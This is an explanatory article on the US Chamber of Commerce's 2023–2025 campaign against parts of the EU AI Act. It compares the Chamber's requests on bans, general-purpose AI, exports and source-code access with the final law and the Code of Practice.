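# The US Chamber of Commerce's campaign against the EU AI Act, 2023–2025

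## Who is the US Chamber of Commerce, and what was it objecting to?

The US Chamber of Commerce (the Chamber) is the largest business lobby in the United States. From 2023 to 2025 it campaigned against parts of the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). It wrote to American and European officials while the EU was negotiating the text. After the Act became law, the Chamber criticized the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models and backed a delay. In the documents that have come to light, it asked for changes and more time, but not for repeal.

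The Chamber's objections predate the campaign. It published ten principles for AI policy in 2019 and sent Brussels its *Comments concerning the European Commission’s Proposed Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) a few months after the first draft appeared. Much of what it argued later draws on those texts, especially the phrase "risk-based".

### The Chamber and its officers

The Chamber, founded in 1912 and based in Washington, is a nonprofit membership organisation under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues. Its members include businesses, local chambers of commerce, trade associations and bodies that represent American business abroad, according to Ballotpedia's *United States Chamber of Commerce*. In written testimony to Congress, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Heather (2025) described members ranging from small firms to global corporations.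 In its *Response to the UK Consultation* (2023), the Chamber said it represents the interests of more than three million enterprises, though this is not a count of its direct members.

US tax law does not require the Chamber to publish the names of its contributors. Surf Wiki's *United States Chamber of Commerce*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, puts its revenue at about $209.5 million, which gives a rough guide to its size. Its lobbying is better documented because federal law requires quarterly reports. For July to September 2024, the Chamber (2024) reported $14.75 million in lobbying expenses and named Sean Heather among its lobbyists. It used the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes state-level and grassroots campaigns as well as contacts with federal officials. The report gives one total for all subjects, including drug pricing and Chinese imports, so it does not show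 how much the Chamber spent on the AI Act.

The EU keeps a Transparency Register in which lobbyists declare what they spend on influencing EU policy. The Chamber gave a registration number, 483024821178-51, at the end of its 2021 comments. The entry for that number has not been found, so the Chamber's current registration status and declared spending in Brussels are unknown.

Heather, the senior vice president for international regulatory affairs and antitrust, was the most visible of the officers handling the AI Act. Heather and Marjorie Chorlins, senior vice president for Europe, signed the Chamber's March 2023 letter to senior American and European officials, and Heather testified on the Act before a House subcommittee in May 2025. Abel Torres, of the Chamber's Center for Global Regulatory Cooperation, was the contact for the 2021 comments and shared that role in 2022 with Jordan Heiber,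 vice president for international digital economy policy. Torres and Zach Helzer, then senior director for Europe, wrote the Chamber's June 2025 statement in favour of a delay (Helzer and Torres, 2025).

The American Chamber of Commerce to the European Union (AmCham EU) is a separate lobby in Brussels, and none of these people spoke for it. Its *Summary Note* (2024) says it "speaks for American companies committed to Europe". It has its own registration number and issues its own positions. The two bodies cooperate, for instance on an annual study of the transatlantic economy, and they often wanted similar things from the AI Act, but an AmCham EU paper is not evidence of the US Chamber's position. AmCham EU's *AI Act updated position* (2022), for example, asked legislators to drop proposed duties for general-purpose AI and to limit the high-risk label to systems that significantly influence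 decisions and involve actual risks to rights, health or safety, which is close to what the US Chamber wanted.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Act in April 2021. The draft regulated uses of AI according to the harm they might do, and the final law keeps that structure. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. It puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. For some others it requires only disclosure, so that people know they are dealing with a machine or looking at a deepfake. It leaves the rest largely unregulated. An expert panel convened by the Chamber acknowledged in its *Report and Recommendations* (2023) that the Commission expected most AI systems to fall outside the high-risk class.

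An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it is a product that EU law already regulates, such as some medical devices, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which has eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Each heading covers only particular uses. Employment, for example, includes software that screens job applicants, but not every program that a personnel department runs. The final text also exempts systems in these fields that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people.

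Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider has to run a risk-management process, control the quality of its training data and keep technical documentation. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and meet requirements for accuracy and cybersecurity. Before sale, the system needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets all these requirements. The provider carries out this check itself for most Annex III systems. The organisation that uses the system, the "deployer", has lighter duties.

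General-purpose AI (GPAI) is AI that can perform many different tasks, such as a large language model. The 2021 proposal did not mention it. AmCham EU recalled that France circulated provisions on GPAI in May 2022, while it chaired the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The subject became one of the main disputes over the Act. The final law has a separate chapter on GPAI models. Providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also test for serious dangers and reduce them, report incidents and keep the model secure. These duties are separate from the rules for high-risk systems, and a language model does not become a high-risk system merely because someone could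 use it in hiring. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises GPAI models, and providers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply.

The Act covers providers that put an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are established, and foreign providers or deployers whose systems produce output for use in the EU. It therefore applies to American developers and distributors, as USLAW Magazine's *The European Union’s AI Act Makes Its Mark* (2025) warned. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches. Heather told Congress that 7 percent was the top of a three-tier scale for "compliance" failures, but did not add that it applies only to prohibited practices.

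Before the Act could become law, the European Parliament and the Council had to settle their own positions and then meet the European Commission in a trilogue, the closed negotiations in which the three institutions agree the final text. They reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, a date that AmCham EU's *Balancing the AI Act* (2023) records. The duties were to start in stages, under Article 113 of the Act:

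| Date | What happens under the original timetable |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The bans begin to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for GPAI models begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining duties begin, including those for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2027 | The duties begin for high-risk AI in already regulated products |

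The EU has since postponed the two high-risk dates.

### What the Chamber meant by "risk-based"

The European Commission accepted feedback on its proposal until 6 August 2021 and received 304 responses, according to JD Supra. The Chamber's comments, dated that day, are friendlier than its later record might suggest. The Chamber commended the "risk-based and proportionate framework" and welcomed the "limited and narrow list" of high-risk applications. It approved of letting companies assess their own high-risk systems and welcomed the exceptions that would let police use live biometric identification in public places.

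The Chamber accepted the law's basic design but wanted particular provisions changed. It said the definition of AI was so wide that it covered ordinary statistical software. It objected that the draft required training data to be "complete" and "free of errors", which no large data set can be. Regulators could demand source code, and the Chamber feared that hackers would then steal it from them. It wanted fines based on a company's EU revenue rather than its worldwide turnover. It also argued that a customer who turned a general-purpose tool into a high-risk system should bear the duties, a point that became more important once the draft covered general-purpose AI.

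The Chamber's tone had hardened by October 2022, when the International Trade Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked for views on AI exports. The Chamber (2022) replied that Europe was writing "onerous" rules on data and AI. It warned that, given the history of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the Act could "govern artificial intelligence well beyond Europe's borders". That worry was partly about the Act's legal reach over foreign providers. But the Chamber also explained elsewhere in its comments that companies design a single product for several markets, so a rule in one large market can shape what they sell everywhere. It wanted Washington to coordinate with Europe through the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a forum set up in 2021 for US and EU officials to discuss trade and technology rules, but saw a growing risk that the EU would "forge ahead on its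 own".

The Chamber's position hardened at least partly because the draft changed. The Chamber complained that many members of the European Parliament and some governments wanted to expand the high-risk list dramatically, or even to label whole sectors high-risk. This objection to proposals for the Act is compatible with the Chamber's praise the previous year.

The Chamber's expert panel, the Commission on AI Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation, gave the fullest account of what "risk-based" should mean. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat John Delaney and the Republican Mike Ferguson, led it. Five of the other ten members worked for companies, including IBM, Salesforce and Bank of America, and the rest for universities and think tanks. After five hearings and more than 87 witnesses, the panel published a report in March 2023 calling for regulation of AI in the United States.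 Insurance Journal's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce Calls for AI Regulation* described this as a departure from the Chamber's typical anti-regulatory stance. According to a notice on its cover, the report reflects only the panel's views, so its details are not formally Chamber policy. The Chamber nonetheless promoted the report and put its call for a risk-based framework in the first sentence of the launch press release, *U.S. Chamber’s AI Commission Report Highlights the Promise of AI* (2023).

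The panel proposed three classes of AI use: low-to-medium, high and unacceptable risk. A use would be considered for the high-risk class if it affected legal rights, safety, freedom, or access to housing, education, employment or health care. The company would then have to carry out an impact assessment, and the classification would depend on the likely effect on individuals and communities. High-risk uses would face legal safeguards and disclosure duties before launch, while industry standards and other nonbinding guidance would cover the rest. The panel opposed compulsory outside audits because the field had no agreed standards for auditing AI and no professional body to train auditors. It thought broad bans were mostly unnecessary, except for conduct that was already illegal or extreme, and it considered the practices banned in the EU's draft extreme.

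The Chamber gave a shorter version in its own name that June. It told the British government that rules should focus on high-risk uses "rather than on entire sectors or technologies" and should fit with existing regulation in industries such as health care. It added that a risk assessment should count the benefits as well as the dangers of replacing a human action with AI.

Both sides used the same word for different methods. Under the AI Act, the legislator decides in advance which uses are presumed high-risk, and a company can look up its product in the annex. Under the panel's scheme, the company finds out by assessing each use. This is an advantage for harmless tools in sensitive fields. Some witnesses contrasted AI that directly affects patients with AI in early drug research, where clinical trials will test any product later. But the company with the most to lose from the high-risk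 label would be the one applying it. The panel partly acknowledged this problem when it suggested that companies might have to disclose their assessments so that public agencies or independent bodies could check them.

The panel also oversimplified the EU's method. Its recommendations said the draft Act covered "all AI uses" within fields such as education and employment, but some 25 pages later the panel correctly described the same provision as applying to "certain AI systems" in eight fields. The error recurred in 2025, when Heather told Congress that labelling entire sectors as high-risk would hurt American companies and called the law risk-based "in name only". By then, the final Act also exempted systems without significant risk.

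### Washington's objections in October 2022

The US government had reached some of the same conclusions before the Chamber sent its 2023 letters. In the *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions*, an informal diplomatic note with the date 24 October 2022 in its file name, American officials commented on the latest draft from the Czech government, which then chaired the Council. They praised the draft's "thoughtful architecture" and asked that each system be judged high-risk or not through an individual assessment of the sources of threat, its vulnerabilities, and the likelihood and size of an impact. They also wanted companies to be able to appeal against the high-risk label. The Chamber's panel made similar recommendations five months later.

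The US government argued that requiring all providers of general-purpose AI to meet the risk-management duties would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", since a supplier may not know what customers do with its model. It wanted clearer limits on when regulators could demand source code. It also objected that the draft didn't define "output" or "used in the Union", so the Act could be read as applying broadly to foreign companies.

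The note clearly overlaps with the Chamber's 2021 comments, but this does not establish who persuaded whom. American officials also had their own concerns. Their note began with cooperation between governments. They feared that US agencies would stop sharing the results of AI systems with European police and border authorities if this meant revealing closely held methods to EU regulators. The Chamber had not raised this in 2021. By the time it wrote to the chairs of the TTC in March 2023, the American side had already raised several of the Chamber's points with Brussels.

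## What did the Chamber ask for while the Act was being negotiated?

In 2023 the Chamber asked for narrower bans, no high-risk duties for general-purpose AI as a whole, no export restrictions, and less regulator access to source code and data. The final Act has no export ban and lets national regulators access the source code of high-risk systems only as a last resort. Its bans are narrower than the European Parliament wanted. The Chamber had also argued against a separate set of duties for general-purpose AI, but the EU adopted one.

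### The letter of March 2023

The Chamber (2023) made these requests on 21 March in a letter to the five co-chairs of the TTC. The US co-chairs were Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Trade Representative Katherine Tai. The EU co-chairs were Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis, both executive vice-presidents of the European Commission. None of the five would vote on the Act, though the Commission would take part in the trilogue. The Council had settled its position the previous December, but Parliament was still debating its own, so the Chamber was responding partly to text the Council had agreed and partly to proposals Parliament might not adopt.

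The Chamber called banning a technology "an extreme remedy". It wanted any ban to cover specific uses, chosen by how serious the potential harm was. Its one example was a proposal in Parliament to stop private companies from using biometric identification, which it said would prohibit many beneficial uses, though it named none. CCIA Europe, the Brussels arm of a trade association for technology companies, gave specific examples that summer in *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023). It argued that a broad ban on biometric identification could cover voice-controlled assistants, and that a ban on emotion recognition at work could cover alarms that wake drowsy drivers.

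The Chamber opposed applying the high-risk requirements to every general-purpose AI system. It argued that the technology has many harmless uses and that Europeans could lose access to useful low-risk products. It wanted legislators to return to the Commission's original method of regulating particular applications, and warned that treating "risk-and purpose-neutral" technology as a new class would change the Act's basic design.

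The word "all" went further than the Council's draft. According to CCIA Europe, that draft focused on high-risk uses of general-purpose AI, and providers could avoid the duties by excluding those uses in their instructions in good faith. The Commission was to adapt the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI later. But CCIA Europe also thought the wording could cover many low-risk systems, even simple models that recognise straight lines. The Chamber therefore had reason to warn about loose drafting, but it overstated what the governments had agreed.

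The third request was to avoid "extraterritorial application and export bans". An export ban stops companies in the EU from selling certain systems abroad, whereas extraterritorial rules bind foreign companies whose products reach the EU. The Chamber's reasons mainly concerned exports. It said that export controls belong in general legislation that does not single out one technology, and that governments should coordinate them internationally and follow World Trade Organization rules. It also warned that a unilateral ban could obstruct cooperation on machine-assisted health care and weather forecasting, but did not explain how. The export ban that Parliament later adopted covered only systems whose use the Act would prohibit in Europe, and the prohibited uses did not include either field as such.

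The Chamber repeated its 2021 warning that source code could be stolen from regulators. It cited foreign espionage and the exposure of personal information, and said that companies might stay out of the EU to avoid these risks. It added that requiring companies to keep data sets for longer than necessary could conflict with privacy rules that tell them to hold as little data as possible. It preferred to delete the access provisions and have regulators test what a system does. If access proved necessary in exceptional high-risk cases, it wanted the authorities to respect the laws that protect commercially sensitive information.

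Testing a system's outputs can reveal a high error rate or unequal treatment of different groups. It is less useful for checking how a company built the system, which the Act also regulates. For instance, the training data for a high-risk system must be relevant and sufficiently representative. A regulator who saw only the outputs would struggle to verify this, so the Chamber's preferred solution would have weakened enforcement of this duty, even though the letter did not ask legislators to remove it.

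### After Parliament's vote

The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The text now included some of what the Chamber had feared. Parliament wanted a complete ban on real-time biometric identification in public places, and bans on emotion recognition at work and on sorting people by sensitive characteristics. It also wanted to forbid companies in the EU from selling prohibited systems abroad.

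On general-purpose AI, however, Parliament departed from the method the Chamber had described in March. It wrote separate duties for "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products. Their providers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and involve independent experts. Providers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. CCIA Europe complained that the foundation-model duties went far beyond those for high-risk systems. It praised Parliament for requiring providers of other general-purpose AI systems only to give documentation and technical help to the companies using them.

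Torres and Helzer (2023) responded for the Chamber on 30 June. They were "skeptical" that the EU could produce a proportionate law, a harsher judgment than anything in the March letter, but most of their specific objections were the same. They again warned against applying high-risk requirements to all GPAI systems and did not mention the new duties for foundation models, which were the more immediate problem for large American developers. They opened with a projection that AI could add up to $13 trillion to the world economy by 2030, which does not measure the cost of the Act.

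Torres and Helzer also objected to "labeling entire sectors as high-risk". But Parliament had added a filter, under which a system in one of the listed fields would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. Their concern that the high-risk list was growing was better founded, because Parliament had added systems that influence elections and the software that the largest social media platforms use to recommend users' posts.

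On 13 September the Chamber sent the Biden administration comments on the Act, which Chorlins (2023) posted on its website.

On 17 October, three days before a US–EU summit, the Chamber (2023) and 13 other associations asked President Biden to "push back against regulatory overreach" in Europe. The signatories included CCIA, the National Association of Manufacturers and the main lobby for American drug companies. The associations listed the AI Act beside EU rules on cloud security, data sharing, digital markets, medicines, corporate sustainability and the chemicals known as PFAS, but did not ask for any particular amendment to the Act. An earlier letter from trade associations, published by the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC), had urged Biden's national security and economic advisers to confront the EU over its digital rules before a visit by the Commission's president.

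In the October letter, the associations made one new claim about the Act, that it would "selectively apply different rules to American, European and Chinese AI models", but did not explain it. The final Act instead applies the same rules to providers wherever they are established. The claim may have referred to a plan, then under discussion, for extra duties on the largest models. On 23 October CCIA Europe (2023) attacked "asymmetric" obligations that would target a few providers. The same day DOT Europe, a lobby for internet companies, complained in its *Open Letter on AI Act Trilogues* (2023) that the Commission was borrowing criteria from the EU's rules for very large online platforms.

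If most of the largest models were American, such duties would fall mainly on American companies. That would be an uneven effect of a neutral rule, a weaker complaint than the one the associations made. It also would not be a reason for European and Chinese models of the same size to face different rules.

### How the requests compare with the final law

The negotiators held five trilogues between 14 June and 8 December 2023. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note from the Council's presidency explaining the result to national ambassadors, describes many of the compromises. Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online.

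| The Chamber's request in March 2023 | Its reason | Final text of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban specific uses, not whole classes of AI | Broad bans would stop beneficial uses | Eight bans, several with exceptions |
| No high-risk duties for all GPAI systems | Many uses are low-risk | No automatic high-risk label, but separate duties for GPAI models |
| No export ban | Unilateral controls could prevent international coordination | No export ban |
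| No extraterritorial application | Same as for exports | The Act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU or whose systems' output is used there |
| No access to source code, or only in exceptional cases | Theft of trade secrets, espionage | Last resort for high-risk systems; broader power for GPAI models |
| No access to private data sets | Same, plus exposure of personal data | Full access for high-risk systems where regulators need it |

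#### Bans

The negotiators kept several of Parliament's additions but narrowed them. The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, with an exception for medical and safety reasons that addresses the objection about drowsy drivers. It bans systems that use biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation. It also bans companies from building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. Police may not rely solely on a profile or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime.

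Parliament's complete ban on real-time biometric identification became a restriction on the police. They may still use it in public to search for missing people and certain victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes. The restriction does not cover private companies, although EU data protection law still limits their use of biometric data. The Chamber therefore got its way on the one example it had given in March. Some other uses of biometrics and emotion recognition went onto the high-risk list, so their providers face duties rather than a ban.

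#### General-purpose AI

The Chamber got what it asked for in a narrow sense, because the Act does not automatically treat GPAI models as high-risk. But the Act created the new regulatory class that the Chamber had opposed, with extra duties for the most powerful models.

The extra duties apply to models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model individually, for example because of its size or its number of business users. According to the Council of the European Union, Parliament had wanted a lower threshold, and the governments had wanted 10^26, ten times the final figure. Providers of these models face the same maximum fines as providers of high-risk systems, but no fines in the first year. Providers of models already on the market when the duties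 began have two more years to comply.

The case for this approach is that a flaw in a powerful model can spread to every product that uses it. The companies that build those products often cannot inspect or repair the model, so rules that apply only to the final use would put the duty on the wrong party. The Chamber did not address this problem in its March letter or June article. Its concern about harmless uses applies more strongly to ordinary GPAI models, but the duties for those models mainly cover documentation and copyright and are far lighter than the high-risk regime it had warned of. The Chamber nevertheless repeated its argument for regulating uses when it attacked the Code of Practice in 2025.

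#### Exports and foreign companies

The final text, which the Council of the European Union published, leaves out Parliament's export ban. Its list of those bound by the Act has no provision for companies in the EU that sell prohibited systems elsewhere. The presidency's note gives no reason for the change.

The final Act still covers foreign companies, including those whose systems' output "is used in the Union". *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024), a legal analysis, contrasts this with the GDPR, which mainly covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. It also points out an inconsistency between the AI Act's introductory recitals, which refer to output *intended* for use in the EU, and the binding article, which does not mention intention. An American company could therefore face a dispute over output that a customer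 took to Europe without the company's knowledge.

The Chamber may have used "extraterritorial application" to mean only the export ban, since CCIA Europe used the same term for that ban. If so, it got everything it asked for on this point. If it also meant the rules for foreign providers, as its 2022 comments on the Act's reach suggest, it lost on the issue that mattered more to American companies.

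#### Source code and data

For high-risk systems, the final rule on access to source code is close to the Chamber's fallback request. Under *Article 74*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a national authority can get the code only if it needs it to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and has exhausted other tests and checks or found them insufficient. The authority must also give reasons for its request and keep what it learns confidential.

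The Chamber asked legislators to remove entirely authorities' access to the data that a provider used to train and test a high-risk system. The Act gives authorities full access to this data where their work requires it, if appropriate through a remote connection with security safeguards.

The rules for GPAI models are broader still. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can request access to a model, including its source code, to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. For a compliance check, it must first find the provider's information insufficient, but this condition doesn't apply to investigations of systemic risk. The Commission must give its reasons and set a deadline, and it can fine a provider that refuses. The dispute over secrecy continued after the Act took effect. In its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements*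 (2026), CCIA Europe warned that draft procedures for these cases would give third parties too much access to files that might contain source code.

### Who else wanted these changes

The Chamber was one of many lobbies making the same case. Four months after the Chamber, CCIA Europe published a nearly identical paragraph on export bans, including the reference to weather forecasting. This suggests they shared a draft or one copied the other. On 29 September around 15 associations, including CCIA and the software lobby BSA, urged negotiators to focus on high-risk uses and not impose strict requirements on general-purpose systems, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023). The German digital industry association BVDW published their statement, the *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation*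 (2023). In November groups representing European and international technology companies again objected to the proposals on general-purpose AI, in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023).

More important, some of the governments that had to approve the law already agreed with parts of the Chamber's case. The Council had unanimously adopted its position more than three months before the March letter, and CCIA Europe thought the Council's treatment of GPAI was closer to the original risk-based approach than Parliament's. The final list of bans also followed changes the governments had accepted before the last trilogue. The governments had their own reason to resist a complete ban on live biometric identification, since they wanted exceptions for their police. On source code, the US government had asked Brussels for clearer limits in October 2022. The Chamber may have helped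 advance these arguments, but the match between its requests and the final text does not prove it changed the result.

Industry also lost on several points where it was united. DOT Europe asked negotiators not to create tiers of GPAI duties, but the final Act includes them. The group also wanted profiling to make a system high-risk only if it had significant legal effects on a person, but under the Act any system on the high-risk list that profiles people remains high-risk. CCIA Europe had called a public summary of copyrighted training data "simply unworkable". The Act requires a summary of all training content, though providers can keep it general enough to protect trade secrets.

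## Why did the Chamber oppose the Code of Practice, and what did it ask Washington to do?

The Chamber thought the draft Code of Practice would expose trade secrets and impose duties that the AI Act does not contain. From December 2024 it asked Washington to raise these complaints with Brussels. The US government sent Brussels similar objections in April 2025, although no known document shows that the Chamber prompted them.

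### How the Code came about

The Act only outlines the duties of general-purpose AI (GPAI) providers and leaves the detail to a code of practice. The AI Office opened a consultation on the code on 30 July 2024, with a deadline of 10 September. Eleven trade associations, including CCIA and DOT Europe, asked for at least two more weeks, according to MLex's *Trade associations call on EU Commission to extend response deadline* (2024). The Chamber's response to the consultation, *FINAL USCC EU GPAI COP Comments* (Chorlins, 2024), was posted on 19 September.

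Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session on 30 September, and model providers had a separate workshop on 23 October, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The experts published drafts on 14 November, 19 December and 11 March 2025. The third draft had two commitments for all providers of general-purpose AI models and 16 more for providers of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

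The experts then missed the Act's deadline of 2 May. An EU official told Euronews (2025) that participants had asked for more time to comment. CCIA blamed the delay on months of debate about matters outside the Act, according to *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025). The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the GPAI duties began to apply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its third, on safety and security, is for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

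*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, promises companies that sign the Code less administrative work and more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance with the Act. Signatories can withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act, and following the Code does not conclusively prove that a signatory complies.

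In testimony to Congress in May 2025, Heather argued that the voluntary Code could become the "de facto benchmark" for the industry. That was a reasonable concern, since a Commission spokesman had said that signatories would enjoy "increased trust" from the AI Office. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Haeck that the challenge was to make the Code's obligations "somehow applicable" to companies that refused to sign.

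### The five objections

Heiber and Torres (2024) set out the Chamber's case on 11 December, eight days before the second draft of the Code appeared. They called the goal of safe AI "commendable" but the first draft "deeply flawed".

The Chamber objected first to disclosing sensitive business information to the AI Office, "downstream providers" (companies that build products on someone else's model) and "potentially the public". It warned that disclosure would discourage investment, and that leaked techniques could help people misuse powerful systems.

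The Act itself requires much of this disclosure. Under Article 53, a provider must document how it trained and tested its model and give the documents to the AI Office on request. It must also tell downstream providers enough to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, quoted these rules and encouraged companies to consider making the documents public, but did not require them to.

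But the experts also asked for details that the Act does not mention. The Act calls for a model's architecture and its number of parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. The first draft added the number and types of layers in the model. It also asked companies to tell downstream providers what share of the training data came from each source. The final transparency chapter, by Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, is more restrained about the model itself:

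| Information | First draft, November 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Exact number for authorities and downstream providers | Exact number for the AI Office only; a range for national authorities and downstream providers |
| Architecture | Description for all; number and types of layers for authorities | General description for all, with a suggested length of 20 words |
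| Training methods | Authorities only | Authorities only |
| Publication | Companies encouraged to consider it | Contact details required; companies encouraged to consider publishing more |

The final Code also requires the AI Office to state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and to ask only for what it strictly needs. The Chamber therefore had reasonable objections to some details of the first draft, but the experts removed or limited several of those details.

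The second objection was that the draft set no robust security measures for the AI Office, which would hold the companies' secrets. The first draft's documentation rules mentioned none. However, the Code lists promises by companies, so it was an unlikely place for rules that bind a regulator. Article 78 of the Act already requires the authorities to protect confidential information and maintain adequate cybersecurity, and the final Code repeats this. The Chamber could still reasonably have asked how the AI Office would meet that duty, since a legal duty does not prove that its systems are secure. Disclosure on request at least means that the office need not hold every company's full file.

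Heiber and Torres added that companies might have to reveal trade secrets to competitors, including Chinese ones. A Chinese company that builds a product on an American model could be a downstream provider, but it would be entitled only to the information meant for downstream providers, which does not include the description of training methods. The final Code also lets providers protect trade secrets when a downstream provider asks for more information.

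The third objection, that the Code went beyond the Act, was the strongest. Heiber and Torres cited "extensive publication mandates" as one example and testing by the AI Office and "undefined third parties" as another. Under the first draft, companies would publish the names of the programs they use to collect training data from the web, whereas the Act requires only a policy for complying with copyright law. The draft also included a measure on independent expert assessments of systemic risk. The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, but its articles do not require outside evaluators.

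The complaint about testing by the AI Office was weaker, since the Act gives the Commission power to evaluate models itself. The experts compromised on outside testing. The final Code still calls for independent evaluators, but makes exceptions for companies that cannot find qualified ones and for models at least as safe as one already assessed. Companies need to publish summaries of their safety documents only if this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

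The Chamber's fourth complaint was about lighter rules for small firms. The first draft excused small and medium-sized companies from some copyright measures and promised them simpler ways to comply, in line with the Act's recitals. Heiber and Torres objected that public safety should not depend solely on a company's size. This is a good argument about dangerous models, which small companies can also build, but a poor argument about copyright paperwork. The drafters had also said that their measures should be stricter for more severe risks.

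By May 2025 the Chamber had turned this into a complaint about favoritism toward European firms. Heather called it "reasonable" to excuse small firms from appointing an AI officer, but suspected that such exceptions were "meant to bolster European firms". He offered no evidence, and a small American company would get the same relief. He also complained that the Act and the Code were especially hard on small companies, which supports the exceptions.

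Finally, Heiber and Torres said the draft diverged from the G7's voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI, which the EU had supported in October 2023. They did not name any conflicting provisions. Some difference was unavoidable, because companies must be able to use the EU's Code to show that they comply with a binding law, including its copyright rules. The texts are also closer than the Chamber suggested on two of its examples, since the G7 governments also asked developers to use independent external testing and to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do.

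### Complaints that the drafts were too weak

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that took part in the drafting, made the opposite complaint about the third draft. It said that providers would have to disclose only "contact details", while information about data, models and governance was optional. It also objected that providers could choose whether to assess risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment by a company that hosts open AI models, also criticised the draft for "diminishing transparency requirements overall".

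CAIDP correctly described what the public would see, and this changed little in the final Code. But CAIDP's description leaves out the documents that companies must prepare for regulators and customers, which worried the Chamber most. The Act separately requires a public summary of the training content. Still, by the spring of 2025 the Chamber had little reason to fear that the Code's documentation rules would make its members' secrets public.

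The dispute about fundamental rights reached Parliament, where Benifei and other lawmakers opposed removing "large-scale discrimination" from the list of risks that companies had to manage. Benifei told Fortune (2025) that there was American pressure, and that it would be "very naive" to expect such concessions to satisfy the Trump administration. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, accused large technology companies of pressing the Commission to dilute the Code. CCIA replied that model providers made up only 5 percent of the participants. The final Code does not restore discrimination to the risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model must assess, though these providers must consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks.

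In his May testimony, Heather repeated all five of the Chamber's December objections, often word for word, even though the experts had published two more drafts by then. He still warned of disclosure "potentially" to the public.

### The appeal to Washington

In December, Heiber and Torres urged American policymakers to "engage with European counterparts" and argue for a more balanced Code. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the Chamber made two more appeals on 12 March.

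The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a submission to the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which was reviewing unfair foreign trade practices. In the submission, *Chamber Comments on Foreign Trade Barriers USTR* (2025), John Murphy, the Chamber's head of international policy, listed eight complaints about the EU. They covered medicines, medical devices, supply chains, deforestation, chemicals, methane and carbon charges, but not the AI Act. This omission does not show that the Chamber considered the Act unimportant, because it put digital policy in a separate annex. The list also omits the EU's rules for large online platforms, which the Chamber strongly opposed.

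The Chamber discussed the draft Code briefly in that annex, under cybersecurity and cloud policy. It said the Code would restrict American AI models more aggressively than European and Chinese ones, but cited no provision. The claim resembles the one in the October 2023 letter to President Biden and has the same weakness, since the Code's commitments do not depend on where a company is based.

The Chamber told USTR to reject broad tariffs, arguing that Americans pay for them and that other countries retaliate. It preferred enforceable trade agreements, and said its lists of foreign barriers were "not intended to justify the application of broad-based tariffs".

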